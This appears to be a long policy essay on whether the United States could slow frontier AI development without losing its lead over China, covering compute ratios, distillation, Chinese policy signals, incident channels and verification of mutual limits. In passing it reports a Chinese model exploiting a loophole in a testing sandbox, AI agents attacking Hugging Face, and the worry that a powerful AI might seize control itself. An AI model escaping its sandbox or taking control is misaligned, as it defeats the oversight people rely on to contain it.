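The illustration also assumes that nothing leaks. A spy could steal the model's weights before its release, and an engineer could hear about a new technique socially and try it within days. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If America delays releases without improving its security, it may give up sales without gaining much of a lead.

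American companies would lose some revenue. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors, since a customer who can't get the newest Claude can keep using the previous one. But companies pay for chips partly out of revenue, so very long delays could shrink the American advantage in compute as well.

### The price of a cap on research compute

A cap on the compute that companies may use for research slows the frontier, so it must reduce the US lead somewhat. The reduction is smaller than most people would guess, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Halving a company's compute therefore cuts its progress by less than half.

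The next calculation is also an illustration. If sixteen times the compute gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling gives 3.25 months, because sixteen is four doublings. For a ratio *R* of American to Chinese compute, the lead from compute alone is 3.25 × log₂ *R* months. Each halving of American compute therefore shortens that lead by 3.25 months.

The effect of distillation then has to be subtracted from the total, which can be done in two ways. 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would make it worth 6.5 months whatever America does. It also says that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would make it worth less as the gap narrows. Both fit today's figures, but they give different answers once America cuts back.

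| American research compute | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 | 3.25 months | −3.25 months | 1.6 months |

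On either view, the United States could halve its research compute without losing its lead. Cutting it to a quarter would use up the whole lead on one view and half of it on the other. The negative value in the last row can't be right, because nobody can overtake a model by copying it, so the last column is probably more accurate when the gap is small. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions of this kind would use up a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

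The 3.25-month figure depends on the 13-month estimate behind it. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* equates a fivefold advantage with only three to six months, or 1.3 to 2.6 months per doubling. If each doubling is worth 7.2 months, one halving of compute could use up a seven-month lead, but the same lead would last through four halvings if each is worth 1.3 months.

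The effect of a cap also depends on whether the cap grows. If America always used half the research compute it otherwise would, it would lose 3.25 months of its lead once and then keep pace, as long as both countries' supplies kept growing at the same rate. If it froze its research compute at today's level while China's doubled every year, it would lose another 3.25 months every year, which could end the lead in the third year even if the cap seemed harmless in the first.

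### The price of ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated how much the main American safety bills would add to the cost of training a model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He supposed that OpenAI might need $25 million to do the same work and $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for complexity, staff and delay, which made it 1%. He added another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits.

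A country that could train a model ten times as big as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as big. At 3.25 months per doubling, the difference is about three days.

Alexander guessed GPT-6's cost before the model existed. If it actually cost $2.5 billion, the same testing costs, again multiplied by ten, would add 10%. The rules would then delay the model by about two weeks, which is still a small part of any measured lead.

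Alexander thinks other kinds of regulation might do more damage. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions, such as a school or hospital, to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. That wouldn't slow the training of any model, so it wouldn't shorten the US lead in training them, but Alexander expects China to compete hardest on putting AI to use. Concern about such rules is reasonable, though it has nothing to do with who trains the best model.

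### Spending the lead and keeping the chips

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in compute matters more than its lead in months. Parrack puts the compute ratio at about nine to one. Even if both countries had the same technical knowledge, the one with nine times the compute could do far more with it.

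More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because some experiments depend on the results of others and can't be run at the same time. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. Since 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5, a laboratory would need about four times the compute to work twice as fast.

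Parrack argues that America could use up some of its lead on safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could put twice as much compute into research as China does, start pulling ahead again, and still have chips left for safety. Even if both countries ended up with equally good models, America could run nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and American laboratories only matched that amount, America would have about seventeen times as much compute left for everything else as China.

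Parrack also doubts that sprinting is faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a company that had gone more steadily might have avoided some of these setbacks. This is plausible, but it can't count for much in an estimate of how much slowing the lead would cover, because nobody knows how many setbacks a slower OpenAI would have had.

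The 3.5 is probably the weakest number here, because it compares one American laboratory with one Chinese laboratory, and China could combine several. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts gathering most of its compute into one national project in 2026. That project ends up with 10% of the world's compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The American advantage in compute would then be at most two to one, and by the same square-root rule, American research would be at most 1.4 times as fast as China's. The forecast is an older one, and as far as the public record shows, China hasn't pooled its compute on anything like that schedule, but a long American slowdown would give it time to.

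Having nine times as many copies would also give little protection against some dangers. If the two countries' models were equally capable, an American water company would lose the head start that lets it patch its pumps before a Chinese model finds the flaw. Parrack would answer that several AI defenders could face each attacker. That might work for software, where defenders can search for flaws around the clock, but it would work less well against a disease.

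### What could upset the sums

All these calculations assume that AI keeps improving in roughly the way it has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the assumption explicit. Its model ties the pace of AI progress to the growth of compute and leaves out human and AI research labour. The model therefore holds only until AI systems can speed up progress by improving software without more chips. Many people who oppose a slowdown expect that to happen soon.

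Faster progress alone wouldn't change how much of the lead a pause uses up. If AI did in one month what now takes six, a seven-month lead would equal three and a half years of today's progress and a six-week pause would forgo nine months of it, but the pause would still take the same share of the lead. This no longer holds if better AI makes its owner improve faster than the follower. Then a small lead grows by itself, and the follower may never catch up with the side that reaches that point first. In that case, the United States should care very much about being ahead when this growth starts, and less about whether it is ahead by three months or seven.

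The feedback from AI into AI research could favour either country. Anthropic expects it to strengthen the side with more chips, because compute helps a laboratory find better algorithms, and AI systems that do research will speed up that process. But Wildeford warns in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a model distilled from an American one also gives China a better starting point for building the next. It isn't clear that the feedback has begun. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show its recent models improving faster, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

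More immediately, American companies are cutting off distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and Hindustan Times reports that it may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that China could fall nine months behind if these barriers hold.

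Blocking access from China and hiding a model's reasoning may not prevent copying for long. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect a model's coding ability from being copied, because customers have to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

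If the barriers do hold, America would have a longer lead and could slow down for longer. But China would be making its remaining progress on its own, so it wouldn't slow down when America did, and delaying American releases would no longer hold it back. Being unable to copy might even make Chinese developers more dangerous rivals. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude would let them close the gap but hardly ever overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this to the Soviet Union, which copied American chips and stayed in second place.

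China could also get more chips, but it won't make many of its own soon. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls badly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Chinese production on that schedule would barely affect a one-year delay, but it could ruin a ten-year cap.

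In the meantime, China's supply of AI computing power depends largely on US government decisions. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of that computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department has recently tightened the rules on renting out these chips, and Zhipu has reportedly had to postpone releases. If a later administration relaxed those rules, the figure of sixteen in the table would fall while the United States was slowing down.

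Several of the estimates also share sources, so they agree more than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both take the 13-month and 6.5-month figures from IFP, and ChinaTalk takes the present lag from Epoch. IFP's more recent figure, that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead, comes from the American AI industry, which wants the government's help to stop distillation. If past gains from compute are a poor guide to future ones, all these numbers will be wrong in the same direction.

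Nobody has yet seen whether Chinese models keep improving when American ones stop for a while. MTS Live argues that Chinese progress would slow too, but concedes that it has little evidence. Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after an American release, according to AI Under Heaven. The American training pauses of 2026 lasted a few weeks, which is too short for Chinese developers to run out of American models to copy.

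## What would China do if American developers slowed down?

"China won't slow down" could mean that China is racing the United States to build the most advanced AI, that it would pull ahead if American developers slowed down alone, or that it would refuse a proposal for both countries to slow down. One of these can be true without the others. Even if China isn't racing, it could still overtake American developers who stopped. And even if it badly wants to lead, it might welcome a joint slowdown as a chance to check the safety of its own systems.

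"China will not slow" combines the same three claims, and people support it with evidence from Chinese sources that varies greatly in weight. A ministry's statement is official policy, though the government may not act on it. A company shows what it wants by what it builds. An expert's comments in a state newspaper do not commit anyone to anything.

### Is China's government racing for the most powerful AI?

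Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called his paper on the AI race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. One reason to call the race a fiction is that the claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" came from Sam Altman, not Beijing. China's 2017 plan was for an AI industry, and a country can want the world's biggest AI industry without trying to build a single system that would let it dominate everybody else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't claim that such a system is impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he lists the assumptions behind the strong version of the race story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader could eventually stay ahead indefinitely. He thinks it plausible that AI will reach that point. So a lasting lead may be possible, and the dispute is about whether Beijing is trying to gain one. "Fiction" is also too strong if it means that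 Americans invented China's ambitions, since the 2017 plan did aim for world leadership.

Observers have called China's strategy "fast follow". As Astral Codex Ten describes it, China expects to take ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it accepts models a year or two behind America's, and uses smuggled chips and stolen techniques to stop the gap from growing to four or five years. Meanwhile it puts its models into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than America does. On this reading, China is competing to deploy AI widely rather than to build the most advanced models first.

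Scott Alexander infers that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence, because if they did, they wouldn't be so relaxed about America getting there a year or two earlier. This inference is weak, because a government that can't get enough chips has to live with a lag whether or not it is relaxed about it.

Better evidence comes from chips that China could have bought but hasn't. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the treasury secretary describes a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. He thinks they are trying to build their own chip industry, which is probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to build the most powerful model would presumably want every H200 it could get. But Chinese companies have also been renting chips abroad, and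 a government that expected the race to last decades might protect its own chipmakers from Nvidia. The small number of orders is therefore stronger evidence against a short-term rush than against a long-term effort to compete.

Some Chinese companies are plainly ambitious. In 2025 *The three main doctrines* listed Alibaba, with Meta, among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and cited a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. Such announcements also attract investors and staff, so it helps to look at what the companies do. In the Bloomberg opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reports Qian's argument that China has got further with self-improving AI than many in the West realise. Westerners miss some of this work because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. If Qian is right,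 finding few Chinese papers that mention "recursive self-improvement" doesn't show that little such work is being done.

The number of new models is less informative. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV. NDTV puts the American total for the month at 10 to 12 or more and names only five companies, so the average American company released at least as many models, although the American figure includes updates and variants. A company can also launch a small, cheap model without getting closer to superintelligence. And ten competing companies are very different from the single national project that the AI Futures Project expected China to begin in 2026.

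Chinese officials and their advisers now take runaway AI more seriously than they used to. Four people who attended talks on AI risk between the two countries in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries as academic, almost theoretical (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the new version. That November the state newspaper China Daily reported the framework's warning that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control.

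Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, in Chinese and English. According to Thorbecke, it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. This concern is close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and it makes Alexander's claim about what the Chinese believe look out of date.

But the framework is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that China's internet regulator issues these documents through a technical committee and has not rushed to make new binding rules. Geopolitechs also thinks academic debates about AI have had limited influence on policy. And an official who believes AI could speed up its own development may conclude that China should build such AI first, as many Americans have concluded about America.

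The public evidence best fits a government that wants to lead the world in AI and is content to let its companies compete, including several that are trying to build the most powerful models. It doesn't show an all-out state effort to build superintelligence. But China's leaders don't deliberate in public, so this evidence can't rule out a well-hidden project.

### Would China exploit an American slowdown?

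China could overtake America even if nobody in Beijing decided to exploit an American slowdown. Ten companies competing for customers would keep going unless the government stopped them. So unless they slowed down because they had fewer American models to copy, America would lose its lead if it paused for long enough, even if China's government had no interest in superintelligence. Showing that there is no race would therefore not refute the third premise.

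In the only official reply to Amodei, China's Foreign Ministry didn't say whether Chinese developers would slow down, speed up or take no notice. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, rejected what Amodei had said about China. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, as Qi reports, and called on everyone to promote AI's "open and inclusive development".

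Two days later the state-run Global Times published Qi's article, in which Chinese experts treated both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals as ways of containing China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down.

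Ma was already wrong, since OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. His mistake still matters if people in Chinese companies and ministries share it, because they would probably take a real American slowdown for a trick and see no reason to slow down themselves.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came closer to saying what a Chinese company would do. According to Thorbecke, who cites Reuters, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", he said, before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would sell more of them if Chinese developers took this advice.

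Taken at face value, Xu's remark suggests that China would be unlikely to follow an American example this year. China might be more willing later, because the remark also implies that Chinese developers would worry more once their own models frightened them. That may happen soon. Thorbecke reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". If Chinese models are six or seven months behind, their developers could by early 2027 have agents as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, or somewhat later if OpenAI was using unreleased models.

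OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown. Chinese companies launched 16 models the next month, but they must have trained most of them before they heard about the pause, and American companies were launching new models too. If China exploited a slowdown, the signs would be bigger training runs, more government chips for the leading laboratories, or a sudden campaign to win over American companies' customers. Outsiders would notice the campaign at once but might not learn about the training runs until the models came out.

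### Would China accept a mutual slowdown?

Chinese officials have made encouraging statements about cooperating on AI. In June 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A month later President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation", Ng and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such remarks by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, quotes Premier Li Qiang asking for a global AI governance framework "as soon as possible". It also includes a call for humanity to keep the ability to press a "stop button at critical moments".

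MIRI was looking for promising signals, so we can't tell from its collection how typical they are. A stop button also commits China to less than a slowdown would, because China could want the power to halt a dangerous system and still want to build it as fast as possible.

China has responded more coldly when American diplomats have brought up limits in private. At the 2024 talks, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

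Amodei's proposal gave Beijing grounds for that suspicion, because the chip controls and anti-distillation measures he wanted would slow China whether or not it agreed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole debate in Washington as one about keeping American dominance and stopping China from catching up. Its illustration shows the article in which Anthropic called on the American government to slow China's AI. Guo was responding to a proposal that would have left America ahead and China short of chips, so his answer is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit that treated both countries alike.

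Americans disagree about when China would be most willing to accept a deal. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering one once it is clear that America will win, because China will then know that it has no better option. On this view, tighter chip controls bring an agreement closer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations lends this some support in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, saying that talks are difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But if Salib is right that Beijing would reject any deal that left it permanently second, China would refuse the offer at the point when Aschenbrenner wants to make it. China might also accept a temporary limit at a time when it would refuse a permanent one.

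The two countries agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of "Track Two" talks, which are private meetings between experts rather than governments. Diplomats can use these meetings to test an idea before either government has to endorse it publicly. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in Biden's White House, says that they helped restart military talks that China had cut off in 2022. Samm Sacks took part in several discussions of AI in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026 and came away thinking that the two countries had a lot of common ground.

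The nuclear agreement shows that China is willing to sign something about AI. But it was easy to sign because it doesn't require either side to give up a product, a customer or a month of research, or to prove that it is complying.

Washington doesn't seem to have offered a mutual slowdown. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But the same week he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. As long as American policy is that nobody should slow down, the claim that China would never agree to a slowdown is a guess, because nobody has proposed one to China.

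### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have discussed a more modest step, an emergency channel for AI. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals in May 2026, and they discussed the channel before Trump's visit to China that month. The first formal dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

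Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

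According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the next round of talks to share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. China's public summary did not list those subjects. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the line, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert.

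Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, a danger Christopher LaRoche described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A crisis line also helps only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the spy-balloon affair of 2023.

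Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear one, but no written statement includes it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's report of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

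None of this slows AI development. Governments would learn through the channel that something had gone wrong only after it happened, and Bessent made clear that the competition would continue. By December, Beijing had shown that it would discuss the dangers of AI with an administration that was tightening chip controls against it that same week, although export controls had been enough to derail the conversation in 2024.

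### What checking a mutual limit would take

If the two countries agreed to slow down, they would need several things to check each other's compliance.

The United States and China would first have to define the limit as something inspectors can measure, such as the amount of compute in a single training run. Each would then need a reliable list of the other's large data centres and the chips inside them. The buildings are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town and satellites can photograph them. The chips are easier to hide, especially smuggled ones, which won't appear in legitimate sales records. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries.

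Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, because the same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A complete halt to large training runs would be the easiest limit to check, because any run of that size would be a violation. Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model to build the next one would be among the hardest. A company could break that rule without building or buying anything, so inspectors would need records of what its employees had asked the model to do to catch it.

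Both governments would also need laws requiring their companies to report, a threshold for what counts as a breach, and technical staff to judge doubtful cases. Triolo thinks the incident channel needs much the same things, so setting it up properly would give the two countries some practice.

The checks would only have to catch cheating before it changed who was ahead. The time available depends on the limit. If both countries agreed to work at half speed but China secretly worked at full speed, it would gain half a month for every month it went undetected. Starting six and a half months behind, it would need 13 months to draw level. If it cheated on a complete pause, it would need only six and a half. These figures assume that China could keep up its full speed without new American models to copy, and that AI doesn't start to accelerate its own development. If it did, a few months of undetected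 cheating could matter much more.

China starts behind, so any American cheating would put it further behind from the first month. It might therefore reasonably insist on stricter inspections than America needed. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to let Chinese inspectors look closely at the models they accuse Chinese companies of copying.

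## Would a Chinese lead be worse than the danger of going faster?

If China wouldn't slow down with America or sign a deal, a long enough American delay would put China ahead. Anyone who opposes the delay for that reason has to show that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the delay would prevent. Bessent came close to claiming this when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, though he presumably didn't mean that a Chinese lead would be worse than an AI killing everyone.

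### What China could do with a lead

Dictators have always needed people to read letters, follow dissidents and, if necessary, shoot at crowds, and some of those people may refuse. Anthropic argues that this dependence has limited how far authoritarian governments could go, and that powerful AI could remove the limit by doing the enforcers' work. In Xinjiang, in western China, security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications on a scale that people alone couldn't manage. China also exports such tools, which have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

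The Chinese armed forces are buying commercial AI too, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that once a country's developers build a model with a new military skill, such as picking out targets by itself, the government could deploy it within weeks. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in models could become a lead in many other technologies that armies need.

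*AI Race*, a ChinaTalk article by Prasad and Welch, focuses more on the economy. It responds to a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Prasad and Welch point out that Germany and Japan had better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies could produce far more. America could do so because it already had a huge civilian industry, including car factories that helped to make tanks and planes. If AI transformed China's economy first, China might have that advantage in a future war.

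Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) illustrates how quickly an economic gap could grow. If two economies start the same size and one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first is nine times as big after ten years. At more familiar rates of 3% and 2%, it would be only about 10% bigger. The economic case for fearing a Chinese lead therefore depends on AI causing growth that no large country has ever had.

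A brief Chinese lead could be dangerous even without such growth. Prasad and Welch take the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from Nick Mulder of Cornell, who uses it for the now-or-never feeling leaders have when they expect their country's position to worsen. If China drew level in AI but didn't expect that to last, Xi might decide to attack Taiwan while he could.

But one of Prasad and Welch's examples also suggests a danger in staying ahead. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become ever more dependent on America. A growing American lead in AI could make China's leaders expect the same. That lead might deter Xi, as Prasad and Welch hope, or convince him that he had to act soon.

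### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most capable AI to set the rules for how everyone uses it. Its paper illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028.

In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a model as big a jump as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, Americans repair their software and democracies write the rules. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate.

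In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI in its economy and armed forces faster than America has. Chinese hackers have got further into the infrastructure of most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, good-enough models in data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives Beijing a good deal of influence over those markets.

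In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones, much as they are now, though the introduction mentions that China might overtake. Most of the harm in the scenario comes from China being close behind and using AI more widely. That is a good argument for the policies Anthropic recommended: tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It is a weaker argument against a pause in training, which wouldn't stop anyone from adopting existing models.

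Nobody loses control of an AI in either scenario, so they can't show which of the two dangers is greater.

### When a small lead could be decisive

All these harms would be much worse if China's lead gave it a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for the ability to achieve "complete world domination". In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz finds that people who want America to race for such an advantage usually argue only that racing is America's best plan. They take for granted that an AI could provide the advantage, that America could build that AI soon, and that it would be good for America to have the advantage.

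*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains how a short lead might be enough to gain such an advantage. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. An example would be the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its planes and tanks. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive, but no country ever had one.

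If AI made progress ten times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would equal a 30-year lead then. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of under four months would be enough. America's current lead of about seven months would be decisive if progress were roughly 50 times as fast.

The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo imagines several projects that can either publish their discoveries for everyone to use or hoard them for themselves. The fastest project builds up the biggest private stock and pulls further ahead, even if the others together discover more. Its lead grows this way only if leaks and spying don't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still didn't build an atomic bomb until four years after the United States did.

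AI companies have been worse at keeping secrets. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it had built it. DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release itself revealed the most important fact, that the method worked. Kokotajlo could reply that he expects the leading companies to "go quiet", and outsiders learn less from a model they haven't seen. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more if progress did become that much faster, and warned that he was arguing by analogy.

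A country might also gain a decisive advantage more slowly, through its economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a computer model of competition between a leader and a follower, run 4,000 times with different assumptions. In 40% to 60% of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. This usually happened because AI was speeding up its own development. It typically took about ten years, though some runs took only three. In 82 runs, the leader reached that point without AI speeding up its own development, mostly by spending its income from AI on more computing power. This typically took over 14 years.

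These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't real-world odds. The model also leaves out allies and military power. It does suggest that a country that fell behind would have time to respond, but should do so early. When the follower waited until the gap was fivefold and then tried to cut off the leader's progress, it avoided a decisive defeat in over 90% of the slower cases, but in only 12% of those where AI was speeding up its own development.

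A much stronger country may still be unable to impose its will on a weaker one. Mateusz gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. North Sentinel is a weak example, since any modern army could take the island if it were willing to kill the people there. It does show that the value of an advantage depends on what the stronger side is willing to do, and many Americans would expect the Chinese government to be willing to do more.

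China would still have to deal with American nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not on any network, so even a very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. A Chinese lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if AI progress had sped up enormously, China had kept its secrets, and someone had found a way around nuclear deterrence.

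Anyone who believes a lead could be decisive should be more afraid of both a Chinese lead and a badly controlled American AI. An AI that could give a government control of the world might take control itself, and Kokotajlo was more worried about that than about a human group taking over.

### No finish line

America won the race to the moon when its astronauts planted a flag there. Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race can't be won this way, because the loser can carry on working the next day. They conclude that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission.

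Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, and so do Prasad and Welch, who distinguish *definite* races, such as marathons, from *indefinite* ones, which never end and in which it matters who is ahead at each moment. Their example is the joke about two hikers who meet a bear. One puts on running shoes, and when his friend says that he can't outrun a bear, he replies that he only has to outrun the friend.

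The objection therefore counters Trump's claim that "Whoever wins AI, wins" but not Prasad and Welch's worry about Taiwan, which requires only a temporary Chinese lead. It still reduces the harm we should expect from a Chinese lead, because whoever falls behind in an indefinite race can recover.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the most advanced chips. These leads lasted because they depend on factories, capital and practical skills that nobody can download. But China doesn't have the lithography machines. If it took the lead in models while America and its allies still made the best chips, America would have a good chance of regaining it.

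### What does the winner do next?

The writer Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what America would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. China would know that AGI was possible and would try to catch up as fast as it could. America could hack China's laboratories, try to get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, share the technology with Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern complains that people who want to race don't say which of these they have in mind, or why a government would really do it.

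The United States was in this position after 1945. It had the only atomic bombs, which guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want its own. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviets could build them. Gwern concedes that an attack might have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

Two answers have since become fairly detailed. In an essay that Mateusz quotes, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies use its military superiority to pressure rivals and a share of AI's benefits to entice them, until they find it better to stop competing. This requires the lead to last long enough for the bargaining to work. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten describes, America would give up its lead in exchange for a deal with China. The two countries would inspect each other's data centres and let AI advance at the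 same agreed rate in both. China might accept because it is losing, so a tie would be an improvement.

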